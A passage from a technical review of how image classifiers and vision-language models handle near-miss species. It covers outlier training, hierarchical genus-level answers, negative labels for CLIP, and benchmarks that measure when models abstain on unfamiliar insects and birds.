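The next table compares an ordinary classifier using MSP with five methods that train on auxiliary moths, with closed-set accuracy beside each result:

| Method | North-eastern North America, AUROC on local moths | Accuracy | Central America, AUROC on local moths | Accuracy | Central America, pretrained, AUROC on local moths | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
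| MSP, no outliers | 86.7% | 89.7% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 86.0% | 89.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 79.8% | 85.3% | 89.5% | 84.0% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| MixOE | 86.2% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 84.9% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| Energy training | 87.4% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 84.2% | 90.6% | 88.0% |
| NovelBranch | 85.5% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 85.6% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Extended | 83.5% | 89.8% | 86.9% | 85.8% | 91.2% | 90.7% |

In north-eastern North America, only energy training beat MSP, by less than a point. In western Europe, no method beat it. Most methods helped in Central America, where the classifier had far fewer training photographs. NovelBranch combined with pretraining gave the best result there, about 3 points above relative Mahalanobis distance without outliers.

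These comparisons somewhat favour the auxiliary methods. Chen and colleagues trained each one only once and, where a method allowed a choice of familiarity score, reported whichever of four did best on the test itself. Gaps of a point or two may therefore not reflect real differences between methods.

Scarce data may not be the only reason for the larger gains in Central America, because outliers also made up a much larger share of the available photographs there. The auxiliary set for Central America had 80,000 images, compared with 72,188 training images of known species. In north-eastern North America, it had 160,000 images, compared with 870,336. Training the north-eastern classifier on a small part of its known images, with outliers in different proportions, would separate the two explanations.

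The choice of outliers also matters. Chen and colleagues repeated the energy training for Central America with Tiny ImageNet images instead of moths as the outliers. AUROC on local moths fell from 90.1% to 85.3%, lower than MSP with no outliers, while AUROC on animals other than moths rose from 91.3% to 93.9%. Training on distant outliers seems to help a network reject distant images, so it can improve an overall average while making near misses harder to reject.

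Chen and colleagues also varied the number of species in the auxiliary set while keeping it at 80,000 images, using the pretrained classifier with NovelBranch. AUROC on local moths improved as the number of species increased, and the effect was slightly smaller on Australian moths. Adding species gives the classifier more examples of how a moth can differ from the known ones than adding photographs of the same species does. A project with a fixed budget for images should therefore collect a few photographs of many related species.

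### What to report

Practitioners should report results separately for each taxonomic distance, with the number of species and images at each. The ranking of methods changes with distance, so an overall average can be misleading. If a method used auxiliary outliers, practitioners should also report which species the outliers came from and how closely those species are related to the test species.

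The report should also state the threshold and give both the share of known images rejected and the share of near misses accepted at that threshold. Krumpl and colleagues argue for a threshold that accepts 99% of known images, because rejecting 5% of good products is usually too costly in practice. In their results, OpenMax had the third-lowest FPR95 of the 22 methods on the near classes but ranked thirteenth by FPR99.

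Closed-set accuracy should be reported with these figures because some training methods reduce it. On the Central American data, outlier exposure improved rejection but lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 84.0%. Another auxiliary method, UDG, lowered it to 76.0%.

Chen and colleagues also report AUOSCR, which combines the two. It is the chance that a random known image is named correctly and scores higher than a random unknown one. In the worked example from the first section, the known images scored higher than near misses in 9 of 12 comparisons, for an AUROC of 75%. If the classifier had misnamed the known image that scored 8, the three comparisons in which that image scored higher would no longer count, and AUOSCR would be 6 out of 12, or 50%.

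AUOSCR, which combines accuracy and rejection, can rank methods differently from AUROC. Averaged over Central America's three unknown sets, outlier exposure had a higher AUROC than NovelBranch (91.9% vs. 89.5%) but a slightly lower AUOSCR (80.5% vs. 81.0%). Practitioners should still report accuracy and rejection separately, since a single number doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes.

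Repeated training runs are necessary too, especially for scores that use features. In north-eastern North America, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC on local moths was 76.6% and 76.9% in two runs but 39.5% in the third. A single run could have made the method look either moderately useful or worse than guessing.

Speed may limit which methods a monitoring station with a small computer can use. In Chen and colleagues' timing test, relative Mahalanobis distance took about 70 seconds to process 4,000 images, and MSP took about 8.

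## Should a classifier refuse a near miss or name its broader group?

The rejection methods in the previous sections let a classifier either name a known class or abstain. When the photograph shows a species of *Abagrotis* outside the known classes, the classifier could instead answer "unknown species of *Abagrotis*". That answer is correct, unlike the name of any known species, and more informative than abstaining.

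### When a broader answer helps

People can often act on the genus alone. Low, Koo and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards AI-Guided Open-World Ecological Taxonomic Classification* that plant identification apps cover 20,000 to 30,000 of the roughly 350,000 known species. They warn that wrong names for the plants left out put conservation decisions at risk. An app could label a maple species it doesn't cover as "maple", which might be all that someone surveying street trees needs. A moth monitoring project could send a moth identified only as *Abagrotis* to a specialist in that genus.

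Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, give a medical example with known classes, in which a classifier assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three types of malignant brain tumour. A system with a higher confidence threshold would reject the scan, even though the total probability of a malignant tumour is 99%. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025), in *ProHOC*, describe a self-driving car that encounters a unicycle. They argue that the car should recognise it as a slow-moving vehicle, because that is more useful than assigning it a wrong class or only labelling it unfamiliar.

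Other users need the exact class. The answer "wheat" doesn't help a machine sort wheat by variety, and a count of one protected species can't include a moth identified only to genus.

Naming the wrong group can also do harm. Some deadly species of *Amanita* look like edible species of *Agaricus*, the genus of the button mushroom. If an app were shown one of them, refusing to answer would be safer than answering "unknown species of *Agaricus*". A classifier is likely to make this mistake when lookalikes belong to different genera. For example, a classifier that mistook a viceroy butterfly for a monarch would name the monarch's genus, *Danaus*, which does not include the viceroy.

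Suppose a correct group is worth 1 to the user, a wrong group costs c, and a refusal is worth nothing. If the group is correct with probability q, naming it is worthwhile when:

q > c/(1 + c)

The classifier should name the group if that answer is more than 50% likely to be correct when c = 1, or more than 99% likely when c = 99. This rule only works if the probabilities are reliable, and they often aren't for near misses.

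### Adding probabilities up the tree

A chat model can write a genus name, but an ordinary classifier has to derive one from its class probabilities. The usual method calculates each group's probability by adding up the probabilities of the known classes in it. Goren and colleagues' Climbing rule starts at the most likely class and moves up the tree until it reaches a group whose probability meets a set threshold.

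Suppose a classifier knows three species of *Abagrotis* and many other moths in the family Noctuidae. It receives three photographs of unlisted *Abagrotis* species, and the threshold is 0.8:

| Photograph | Three known *Abagrotis* species | Genus *Abagrotis* | Family Noctuidae | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.98 | *Abagrotis* |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 | The first species, which is wrong |
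| 3 | 0.45, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Noctuidae |

Climbing to a broader group gives the genus for an unfamiliar moth only when the classifier splits its probability among sibling species. If one sibling gets 0.95, the classifier wrongly names that species. Raising the threshold to 0.96 would correct this error, but the classifier would then give only the genus for known moths that it now names correctly with a probability of 0.95.

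For all eight of Lang and colleagues' high-scoring bird photographs, the classifier would have been right if it had named the group one level broader than its answer. But no practical threshold would make a classifier choose the broader group when its probability for the narrower class rounds to 1.00.

Climbing also can't stop at a genus with only one known species, because the genus and the species have the same probability. This is a serious limitation for collections such as iNat2021, where small genera are common.

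Even when the classifier names only the genus *Abagrotis*, the moth may be a known species with a lookalike on the list, so you can't tell from that answer alone whether the species is new.

### Climbing on uncertain known classes

Goren and colleagues tested Climbing on 1,115 ImageNet classifiers, using only images of known classes. Their results therefore show how it handles uncertainty between known classes, but they don't test whether it rejects unknown ones.

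They count an answer as correct if it is the true class or any group that contains it. A classifier could then avoid all errors by always answering with the root of the tree, so they also measure how specific the answers are. If a group contains n of the N known classes, its coverage is:

coverage = 1 − log n / log N

Coverage is the information content from Lin similarity, calculated over the known classes and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With 1,000 known classes, coverage is 1 for a single class, 0.67 for a group of 10, 0.33 for a group of 100 and 0 for the root.

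Raising the threshold lowers both the error rate and the coverage. Goren and colleagues plotted error against coverage and used the area under the curve as a score, where lower is better. Climbing reduced this area by an average of 14.9% compared with refusing every uncertain image. Part of the gain came from temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant so that confidence better matches accuracy. When the refusing classifiers also used temperature scaling, the reduction was 12.5%.

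They also tried a penalty that depends on how serious a mistake is:

penalty = 1 − coverage of the lowest shared group / coverage of the answer

Suppose a classifier calls a Labrador a golden retriever, and retrievers make up five of the 1,000 classes. The retriever group has a coverage of 0.77, so the penalty is 0.23 instead of 1. Climbing's gain fell to 4.7% under this rule, probably because the penalty for close mistakes was so small that avoiding them helped less. The rule would be a poor choice for identifying mushrooms, where confusing two close relatives can be fatal.

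Goren and colleagues also show how to choose the threshold for a target accuracy, using a separate set of labelled images. The average coverage was 0.76 for a target of 95% and 0.40 for a target of 99%. The method guarantees the target only if new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and near misses do not. If 20% of the images were near misses and the classifier gave a true answer for only 40% of those, accuracy would fall from 95% to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%.

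### Scoring answers that are too coarse or too specific

A test with unknown classes needs a correct answer for each of them. *Fine-Grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (Linderman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the lowest group in the classifier's tree that contains the unknown class. For example, the junco is an unknown class in its test, and the correct answer is "bird". Wallin and colleagues use the same rule.

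Both papers score an answer by its path length from the correct one. Steps down from the lowest shared group to the answer make it too specific, and steps down to the correct group make it too coarse. For an unlisted *Abagrotis*, the scores would be:

| Answer | Steps too specific | Steps too coarse | Distance | Is it true of the moth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Abagrotis* | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| *A. alternata* | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
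| Noctuidae | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| *Feltia*, another genus in the family | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| A species of *Feltia* | 2 | 1 | 3 | No |

The wrong species and the correct family both score a distance of 1, although only the wrong species is false. The average distance therefore doesn't show how often a classifier misnames near misses. Linderman and colleagues also report overly specific and overly coarse steps separately. Their classifier's errors were mostly too specific on unknown classes and mostly one step too coarse on known classes.

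The distance also gives near misses little weight. Naming a sibling species counts as an error of 1, while naming a known species for a bird from an unlisted order can count as 4. A method could greatly improve its average by handling distant classes better while still misnaming most near misses.

### A decision at each branch

Linderman and colleagues trained a network to make a separate decision at each branch of the tree. Suppose it gives "animal" a probability of 0.98, "bird" 0.95 among animals, and "house finch" 0.60 among birds. Multiplying along the path gives 0.98 for animal, 0.93 for bird and 0.56 for house finch. With a threshold of 0.9, the answer is "bird".

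Training rewards correct decisions along the path to the true class, which teaches the network about broader groups, as hierarchy-supportive training does. It also teaches each branch to give its options equal probabilities when an image belongs elsewhere. For example, the branch that separates kinds of birds learns to give each kind the same probability when the image shows a dog.

On a test built from 100 ImageNet classes, the classifier gave the exact correct answer for 73% of unknown images and 74% of known ones. When it always named a class, its accuracy on known images was about 83%.

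### A network for each depth

In their ProHOC method, Wallin and colleagues train a separate network for each level of the tree. For moths, one network would name the family, another the genus and another the species. They also add an "other" option to every group, such as "other *Abagrotis*".

No training image shows an unknown class, so the probability of "other *Abagrotis*" has to come from the species network's doubt. If P is the total probability of the known *Abagrotis* species, the simple version uses the remainder, 1 − P. The full version adds the entropy H, which is high when the known species share the probability evenly. It then rescales the result:

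s = H + (1 − P)

probability of "other" = s/(s + P)

For the first photograph in the earlier example, P is 0.90 and H is 0.87, so "other *Abagrotis*" gets 0.52 instead of the 0.10 it gets in the simple version. For the second photograph, "other *Abagrotis*" gets only 0.13, and the wrong species still scores highest.

ProHOC then chooses the answer with the smallest expected distance from the truth. If we use the simple version's probabilities for the first photograph and treat the genus as certain, answering *Abagrotis* has an expected distance of 0.90, because the moth has a 90% chance of being one of the known species, which are each one link from the genus. Answering with the first species has an expected distance of 0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.00. ProHOC therefore answers *Abagrotis*, even though the first species is the most probable single option.

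Wallin and colleagues tested both versions on iNaturalist19, with 721 known species and 289 unknown ones. They averaged the results so that each correct answer, whether a species or a group, counted equally:

| Method | Exact answers, known | Exact answers, unknown | Mean distance, known | Mean distance, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name a species | 72.4% | 0% | 0.85 | 2.23 |
| A decision at each branch | 68.1% | 8.4% | 0.80 | 1.76 |
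| ProHOC, simple | 66.1% | 18.0% | 0.77 | 1.34 |
| ProHOC, full | 57.7% | 35.6% | 0.78 | 1.10 |

The full version did best on unknown species but still found the exact group only about a third of the time. It named fewer known species correctly, yet its mean distance on them was slightly lower than when the classifier always named a species. For many of the known species it got wrong, it gave a group that was correct but too broad.

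The share of exact answers on unknown species rose to 49.6% with features from DINOv2, a larger network trained on unlabelled images. Wallin and colleagues point out that DINOv2's training images included the unknown classes.

They also tested whether a separate network for each depth named the group more accurately than adding up one network's probabilities. On unknown images, the network for the correct depth did better on all three datasets, by 2.9 points on iNaturalist19, 1.6 on an ImageNet subset and 17.0 on aircraft. Lang and colleagues had found the opposite for known birds, where a species classifier identified orders better than a classifier trained on orders.

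Pretraining may explain part of the difference. Wallin and colleagues started the iNaturalist19 and aircraft networks from ImageNet weights, so those networks did not have to learn detailed features from broad labels alone. They trained the ImageNet-subset networks from scratch, as Lang and colleagues did, and those networks gained the least.

A classifier can also name groups for near misses and refuse unrelated images. When Wallin and colleagues let their aircraft classifier refuse by answering with the root of its class hierarchy, it refused 78% to 94% of the images from three unrelated datasets. Its average rate of exact answers on known and unknown aircraft fell only from 50.3% to 47.1%.

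### Do the tests hold out close or distant classes?

The 73% result from Linderman and colleagues is weak evidence about near misses, because only two of the 17 classes they held out were close to known classes. The other 15 came from large branches near the top of the tree. If each class had the same number of images, a classifier could reach 88% by getting all 15 distant classes right and both close ones wrong.

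Their method did much worse when Wallin and colleagues retested it, giving exact answers for 8% to 14% of unknown images across the three datasets, even though the retest used the test images to choose the method's thresholds. But the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Wallin and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise distance rather than to get the most exact answers, and their datasets had different mixes of held-out classes.

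Linderman and colleagues also measured rejection of the close classes alone. The table compares the AUROC of their path probability with that of MSP from an ordinary classifier:

| Test | Close classes held out | MSP | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes | 2 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, more balanced | 10 | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| All of ImageNet-1K | 54 | 74.3% | 72.9% |

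Training on the hierarchy gives a clear advantage in the smallest test but not in the largest. It may still help a classifier name the right group, but these results give little reason to expect the classifier to reject near misses more reliably.

Wallin and colleagues averaged their results over classes held out at several depths, but the results varied widely between groups. The best group, unknown species of *Amanita*, had a mean distance of 0.45. Every inexact answer is at least one link away, so ProHOC must have named the genus for at least 55% of these images. The worst group, unknown species of the flowering plant genus *Lysimachia*, had a mean distance of 2.66, although they too belonged to a known genus. Wallin and colleagues note that the known and unknown flowers differed greatly in colour and shape.

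### How the choice of tree affects the score

A group is hard to recognise if its members don't look much alike. In the WordNet-based tree that Wallin and colleagues started from, analogue and digital clocks were siblings, while a laptop and a computer keyboard were nine links apart. They rearranged the tree to put similar-looking classes together, reducing it from 234 groups to 66. They also dropped ten classes, including the umbrella and the sundial, because these had no clear visual relatives.

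These changes make the correct answers more reasonable, but they also make the test easier than one based on an unedited tree. Removing levels shortens distances, so a mean distance of 1.2 on one tree may represent worse performance than 1.5 on another. Even on the edited tree, unknown game equipment had a mean distance of 4.22, compared with 0.34 for unknown songbirds.

Linderman and colleagues compared three class trees on ImageNet-1K, rejecting unknown classes based on the average uncertainty of the decisions along the path through the tree. AUROC was 74.2% with the full WordNet tree, 71.3% with a pruned version and 79.8% with a two-level tree, although the training settings for the last differed slightly. They suspect that deep, uneven branches make the network harder to train. However, the two-level tree has only one broader group for each class. If that group is the genus, the classifier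 cannot answer with the family, such as Noctuidae, when it is unsure of the genus.

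## Do vision-language models abstain on near misses?

The classifiers in the previous sections get their known classes from the labels on their training images. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, can get them from a prompt instead. Some of these models, such as CLIP, compare an image with a list of class names and pick the closest. Others, such as GPT-5, write answers to questions about an image.

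### The prompt sets the known classes

If a user gives CLIP the names of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, those become its known classes. Adding "tayra" to the list makes the tayra a known class without further training. An unknown class is therefore only one whose name is missing from the list. CLIP may have learned from many captioned photographs of tayras, so the earlier doubts about pretraining apply to almost every test of these models.

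A model that answers open questions has no list of classes, and whether it appears to recognize a species can depend on the prompt. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models that anyone can download, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. When asked for an organism's common name, the models gave the right one for 3.9% of images on average. When given four names to choose from, they picked the right one for 64.5% of the same images, while guessing would give 25%.

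A tester can't hold out classes from a model that someone else has already trained. The usual substitute is a species the model is unlikely to have seen, because few photographs of it exist or because biologists described it only recently. The tester usually can't search the training data to confirm that the species is absent.

### Negative labels

CLIP measures how similar an image's features are to those of each class name. Dividing these similarities by a small constant, usually 0.01, gives logits, so MSP can serve as a familiarity score here too. The softmax still assigns all the probability to the listed names.

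NegLabel, a method from 2024, adds a second list of names that the classifier should reject. These negative labels act as a vocabulary for things outside the known classes. The familiarity score is the known names' share of the total:

score = K/(K + N)

K is the sum of exp(similarity/0.01) over the known names, and N is the same sum over the negative labels.

Suppose a photograph of a tayra has a similarity of 0.28 to "weasel", and its similarities to the other known names are too low to affect the score. If the closest negative label is "harbour", with a similarity of 0.15, the score is above 0.9999 and the classifier accepts the image as a weasel. If the negative labels include "tayra", with a similarity of 0.30, the score falls to 0.12. A negative label therefore has little effect unless it fits the image about as well as the closest known name.

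NegLabel takes its negative labels from WordNet and keeps those least similar to the known names. This makes it less likely to reject known objects, but it also tends to discard names like "tayra". Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 5,000 WordNet labels chosen this way with names from GPT-5.4, the language model that also helped their annotators. They asked it for 20 close siblings of each ImageNet-1K class and removed any that were already known classes, leaving about 19,600 names.

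The table shows the average FPR95 for eight image-text models released between 2021 and 2025:

| Test set | MSP, known names only | WordNet labels | GPT-5.4 siblings | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 41.8% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% |
| NINCO | 60.9% | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 65.7% | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 79.7% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% |

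The WordNet labels nearly solved the plant test but lowered FPR95 by only 5 points on the near misses in Fi-ImageNet-1k. The siblings lowered it by 21 points on the near misses but hardly at all on the plants. Two of the eight models did worse on Fi-ImageNet-1k with the WordNet labels than with the best score that used only known names.

Using both lists is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect. On the near misses, using both did almost as well as using the siblings alone.

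The source of the labels mattered more than their number. When Rozumnyi and colleagues merged ten rounds of answers from GPT-5.4, FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k stayed near 59% with 20 to 40 siblings per class and rose to 60.9% with all of them, about 74 per class. This is probably in part because close names also take a share of the total from known images, which lowers their scores. Suppose a photograph of a weasel has a similarity of 0.30 to "weasel" and 0.28 to "tayra". Its score is 0.88 with that one negative label but only 0.27 with 20 equally close labels. The tester then has to lower the threshold to keep accepting 95% of known images, which lets in more near misses.

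The wording of the language model prompt also matters. EOE, an earlier method, uses a prompt for a few hundred likely outliers for the whole list of known classes. With 500 names, its average FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 70.2% with a prompt for fine-grained alternatives and 83.4% with a prompt for near outliers in general. The 83.4% result was worse than using no negative labels.

With both lists, SigLIP 2, a 2025 model, accepted 51.2% of the near misses, which is clearly better than the best supervised classifier's 64.4% but still more than half. The comparison may slightly favour GPT-5.4's names, because the annotators chose the images partly from its descriptions.

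Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried the 522 correct names of the unknown classes as negative labels. The average FPR95 dropped to 13.8%, and SigLIP 2 reached 6.0%. They conclude that the models' features are good enough and that the missing names are the main obstacle. The models can evidently tell most of these classes apart once they have the names, but a list of exactly the right 522 names is easier to use than any real list because it has no unnecessary names to compete with the known classes.

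Negative labels are also of limited use for undescribed species. The 59 probable new moths from Barro Colorado Island had no species names to use as negative labels. A user could use the names of related moths instead, but that would help only if the new moth resembled one of them more than it resembled a known species.

### Twelve models and the answer "Unknown"

A vision-language model can abstain by answering that it doesn't know. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi et al., 2025) tested 12 models, from 2024 and 2025, on photographs of insects. The prompt asked for each insect's order, family, genus and species, and told the models to answer "Unknown" at any level where they were uncertain.

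Chiranjeevi and colleagues' test has 200 photographs of 100 known insect species from iNaturalist and 237 photographs of 100 species that the models had probably never seen with a label. An entomologist's team photographed most of the second group at lights in Brazil, Ecuador and Panama. The researchers call these species novel, by which they mean novel relative to the models' training data, and they note that other experts might recognise some of them. They matched the known insects to the unfamiliar ones by order and family but didn't choose pairs from the same genus, so the test doesn't isolate near misses.

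For a known insect, an answer counts as correct if it names any species, even the wrong one. For an unfamiliar insect, the correct answer is usually "Unknown". These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Named a species, known insects | Correct, unfamiliar insects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 58.7% |
| o3 | 31.5% | 80.2% |
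| Llama 4 Scout | 24.5% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 77.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.0% | 87.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 87.8% |

Claude 3 Opus and Grok 2 Vision share the best result on unfamiliar insects, 87.8%, but Claude 3 Opus never named a species for a known insect, and Grok 2 Vision did so for only 1% of them. A model that always answered "Unknown" would probably get the same result. That score corresponds to 208 of the 237 images, and the other 29 may belong to the 12 unfamiliar species that have a species label, for which answering "Unknown" would count as an error.

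Against that baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 29 points on unfamiliar insects while naming a species for 40% of the known ones. A model that named a species for a random 40% of all the photographs would lose about 30 to 35 points, so Gemini's refusals were hardly selective. By the same calculation, o3 would have lost 24 to 28 points if it had chosen photographs at random, but it lost only 8, so its refusals did depend on whether the insect was known or unfamiliar. The photographs may partly explain this, because most of the unfamiliar insects were sitting on a white sheet in front of a lamp.

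A model that never named a species would have lost almost no correct answers on this test, because none of the 12 models scored above 3.0% for naming known insects correctly. GPT-4.1 named a species for 122 of the 200 known insects, but its score for naming the right one was 0.0%.

GPT-4.1 named broader groups well only for known insects, and only at the level of order. Its score for the order, which combines missed and false answers across the orders, was 100% on known insects and 49.5% on unfamiliar ones. Its score for the family was 44.3% on known insects and 16.7% on unfamiliar ones, so a user could not safely replace each "Unknown" with the model's family name.

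### Photographs with too little evidence

For *RealBirdID*, Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,253 photographs of birds that iNaturalist users could identify only to the genus. The users' comments gave a reason, such as a hidden wing, a poor image or the need to hear the bird's call. These photographs test whether models abstain when evidence is missing, another of the reasons described at the start, rather than when the species is unknown. The companion set has 31,885 photographs of 3,442 species from the same genera, and users agreed on the species in these photographs.

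Even the photographs meant to be answerable were hard. BioCLIP, a 2024 image-text model trained on organisms, chose the right species for 17.0% of them. Among models that answer in words, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 12.7%, followed by GPT-5 with 10.4%. Lawrence and colleagues ran these two 2025 models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. BioCLIP 2 reached 41%, but they left it out of the main comparison because its training data included more than half of the answerable photographs.

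Lawrence and colleagues used each model's highest species probability as a familiarity score and measured how well it separated answerable from unanswerable photographs. AUROC ranged from 39.2% to 53.2% across 16 models, so none did much better than guessing. Models that were better at identifying species were not generally better at abstaining. SigLIP had the highest AUROC but identified only 3.7% of the answerable birds, while BioCLIP's AUROC was 49.6%. Among the ten image-text models, they found no significant correlation between the two abilities. They report a coefficient of 0.60, but the figures in their results table give about −0.2.

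An AUROC below 50% means that a model tended to be more confident about the unanswerable photographs than about the answerable ones. The mix of birds probably contributes to this result. Crows, large gulls and kingbirds make up about 29% of the unanswerable photographs whose genera Lawrence and colleagues list, while the answerable set includes species from around the world, many of them rarely photographed. GPT-5 named the correct genus for 58.6% of the unanswerable photographs and 45.6% of the answerable ones, which suggests that the unanswerable birds were more familiar to it. Comparing answerable and unanswerable photographs of the same few species would remove this difference in familiarity.

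The people who identified the answerable birds knew where each photograph was taken, but the models did not. When Lawrence and colleagues used the location to shorten the list of possible species, the models' average score for accuracy and specificity combined rose from 57.2 to 88.1. But the average AUROC for abstaining on unanswerable photographs rose by only 2 points, and it fell for the models that answer in words.

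### Does telling a model to refuse help?

Lawrence and colleagues also tested written refusals by four models from 2024 and 2025. They asked for the species in three ways: a plain question, a question with a note that the photograph might be unanswerable, and a question with an instruction to refuse if unsure. They wrote 15 paraphrases of each.

When asked the plain question, the models usually named a species. Qwen2.5-VL refused 15% of the unanswerable photographs on average. Telling it to refuse if unsure raised the average to 67%, but also raised the standard deviation between the 15 versions from 7 to 14 points. Telling it that the photograph might be unanswerable did not have the same effect. Gemma 3 refused only 1% to 2% of the photographs, whatever the instruction.

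These rates cover only the unanswerable photographs, so they don't show how often the instruction makes the model refuse answerable ones. Suppose there are 100 photographs of each kind. If the instruction raises refusals from 15 to 67 on the unanswerable photographs and from 5 to 10 on the answerable ones, it prevents 52 unsupported answers but adds five unnecessary refusals. If refusals rise from 15 to 67 on both kinds, the model is only refusing more often, and a user could get the same result by discarding answers at random. Qwen2.5-VL's probabilities didn't help separate answerable from unanswerable photographs, with an AUROC of 41.7%, but its written refusals could be more selective.

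TerraIncognita does report both groups, but every model received the same instruction, so its results can't show what the instruction changed. Neither study fully answers the question. Together they show that a prompt can make some models refuse much more often, and that frequent refusal can be nearly worthless, as with Claude 3 Opus. Anyone who plans to rely on a prompt should test several wordings on both known images and near misses.

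The stated reason for a refusal was often wrong too. When only the bird's call could have identified it, the reason given was almost always the photograph's quality or angle. A user who took a better photograph in response would often still be unable to identify the bird. The model with the highest refusal rate refused on 28% to 29% of the photographs, whichever of the three problems they had.

### Two photographs, one animal or two?

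Another way to study near misses is to test whether a model can tell two similar things apart. This measures discrimination, which a model needs for abstention, but doesn't let the model abstain. One part of Bio-VQA tests whether a model can tell if two photographs show the same individual animal. The animals are whale sharks, belugas, hyenas, leopards and zebras, many of which people can recognise by their markings.

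Rayeed and colleagues used a separate network to measure how alike the photographs look, then built three sets of pairs. In the easy set, photographs of the same animal look alike and photographs of different animals do not. The random set pairs photographs regardless of appearance. The hard set pairs the photographs of different animals that look most alike and the photographs of the same animal that look least alike.

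They separated a model's ability to tell the pairs apart from its tendency to answer "yes". H is the share of "yes" answers when the animal is the same, and F is the share when it is different. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1:

ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

If a model answers "yes" to 80% of the same-animal pairs and 30% of the others, d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16. If it answers "yes" to 60% and 70% on harder pairs, d′ is −0.27, which is worse than guessing, and c is −0.39. A more negative c means a stronger bias towards answering "yes".

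On the hard pairs, d′ was negative for 17 of the 18 models. Seventeen models were also biased towards "yes", and the bias grew stronger as the pairs got harder. This resembles the familiarity trap that Lang and colleagues describe in classifiers.

The result is only indirect evidence about near-miss species. The models had to tell individual leopards apart, which usually requires noticing finer differences than identifying species does. Rayeed and colleagues also built the hard set to mislead any method that relies on overall resemblance, and it misled a specialist network for recognising individual animals just as badly (d′ of −0.97). All 18 models were downloadable and had at most 38 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the largest commercial models.

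### New species and their closest relatives

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) tested two commercial models from 2026, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 297 species, nearly all animals, described as new in articles published since 2025. The models' training data probably contains few descriptions of these species, although photographs of them may have been online under another name.

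The model receives one photograph of the new species and three photographs of other species, marked as different. It must then classify another photograph as showing the new species or not. Ogata and colleagues drew the other species from the same genus, family, order, class or phylum, which correspond roughly to distances of 1 to 5 hops. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on photographs of the new species and the accuracy on photographs of other species, so guessing gives 50%.

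| Other species from the same | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 4 Argon | Qwen3-VL 32B | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genus | 75.7% | 76.2% | 72.2% | 68.2% |
| Family | 79.1% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 73.0% |
| Order | 82.9% | 82.2% | 82.7% | 76.3% |
| Class | 95.5% | 94.4% | 97.1% | 92.0% |
| Phylum | 97.5% | 92.6% | 96.1% | 82.6% |

Near misses were still hard for the newest models. GPT-6.1 Terra was wrong about 2.5% of the time when the other species shared only the phylum and 24% when they came from the same genus. At the genus level, it was only 3.5 points ahead of Qwen3-VL 32B, a downloadable model from 2025.

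The task may be somewhat easier than it should be, because the photographs of the new species came from the articles and the others came from iNaturalist. A model could partly rely on differences in lighting or background. That would raise the scores at every rank, so it doesn't explain why scores are lowest within a genus.

Ogata and colleagues also tried having the model list the new species' visible features, remove those shared with the other species, and judge the new photograph by the remaining features. With Qwen3-VL 32B, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 85.0% within an order but only from 72.2% to 72.3% within a genus. They suggest that closely related species differ in details the model doesn't perceive, so reasoning about the listed features can't help.

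A second test used generated pictures of animals with a chosen shape, texture and pattern to separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning. InternVL3.5-38B was 95.9% accurate when it received a correct written list of the features and 68.1% accurate when it relied on its own list, so most of its errors came from misreading the pictures. Qwen3-VL 32B was 77.7% accurate with the correct list and 71.4% accurate with its own, so it made many errors even when it had the correct features.

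GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon had to answer yes or no in this test, so their results don't show how often they would abstain. The refusal rates above come from models released in 2024 and 2025 and may not apply to newer ones. A tester could use the same photographs to measure abstention by giving the model examples of several known species, adding an unlisted species from the same genus, and allowing "none of these" as an answer. Including new photographs of the known species would show how many correct identifications the model lost by refusing.
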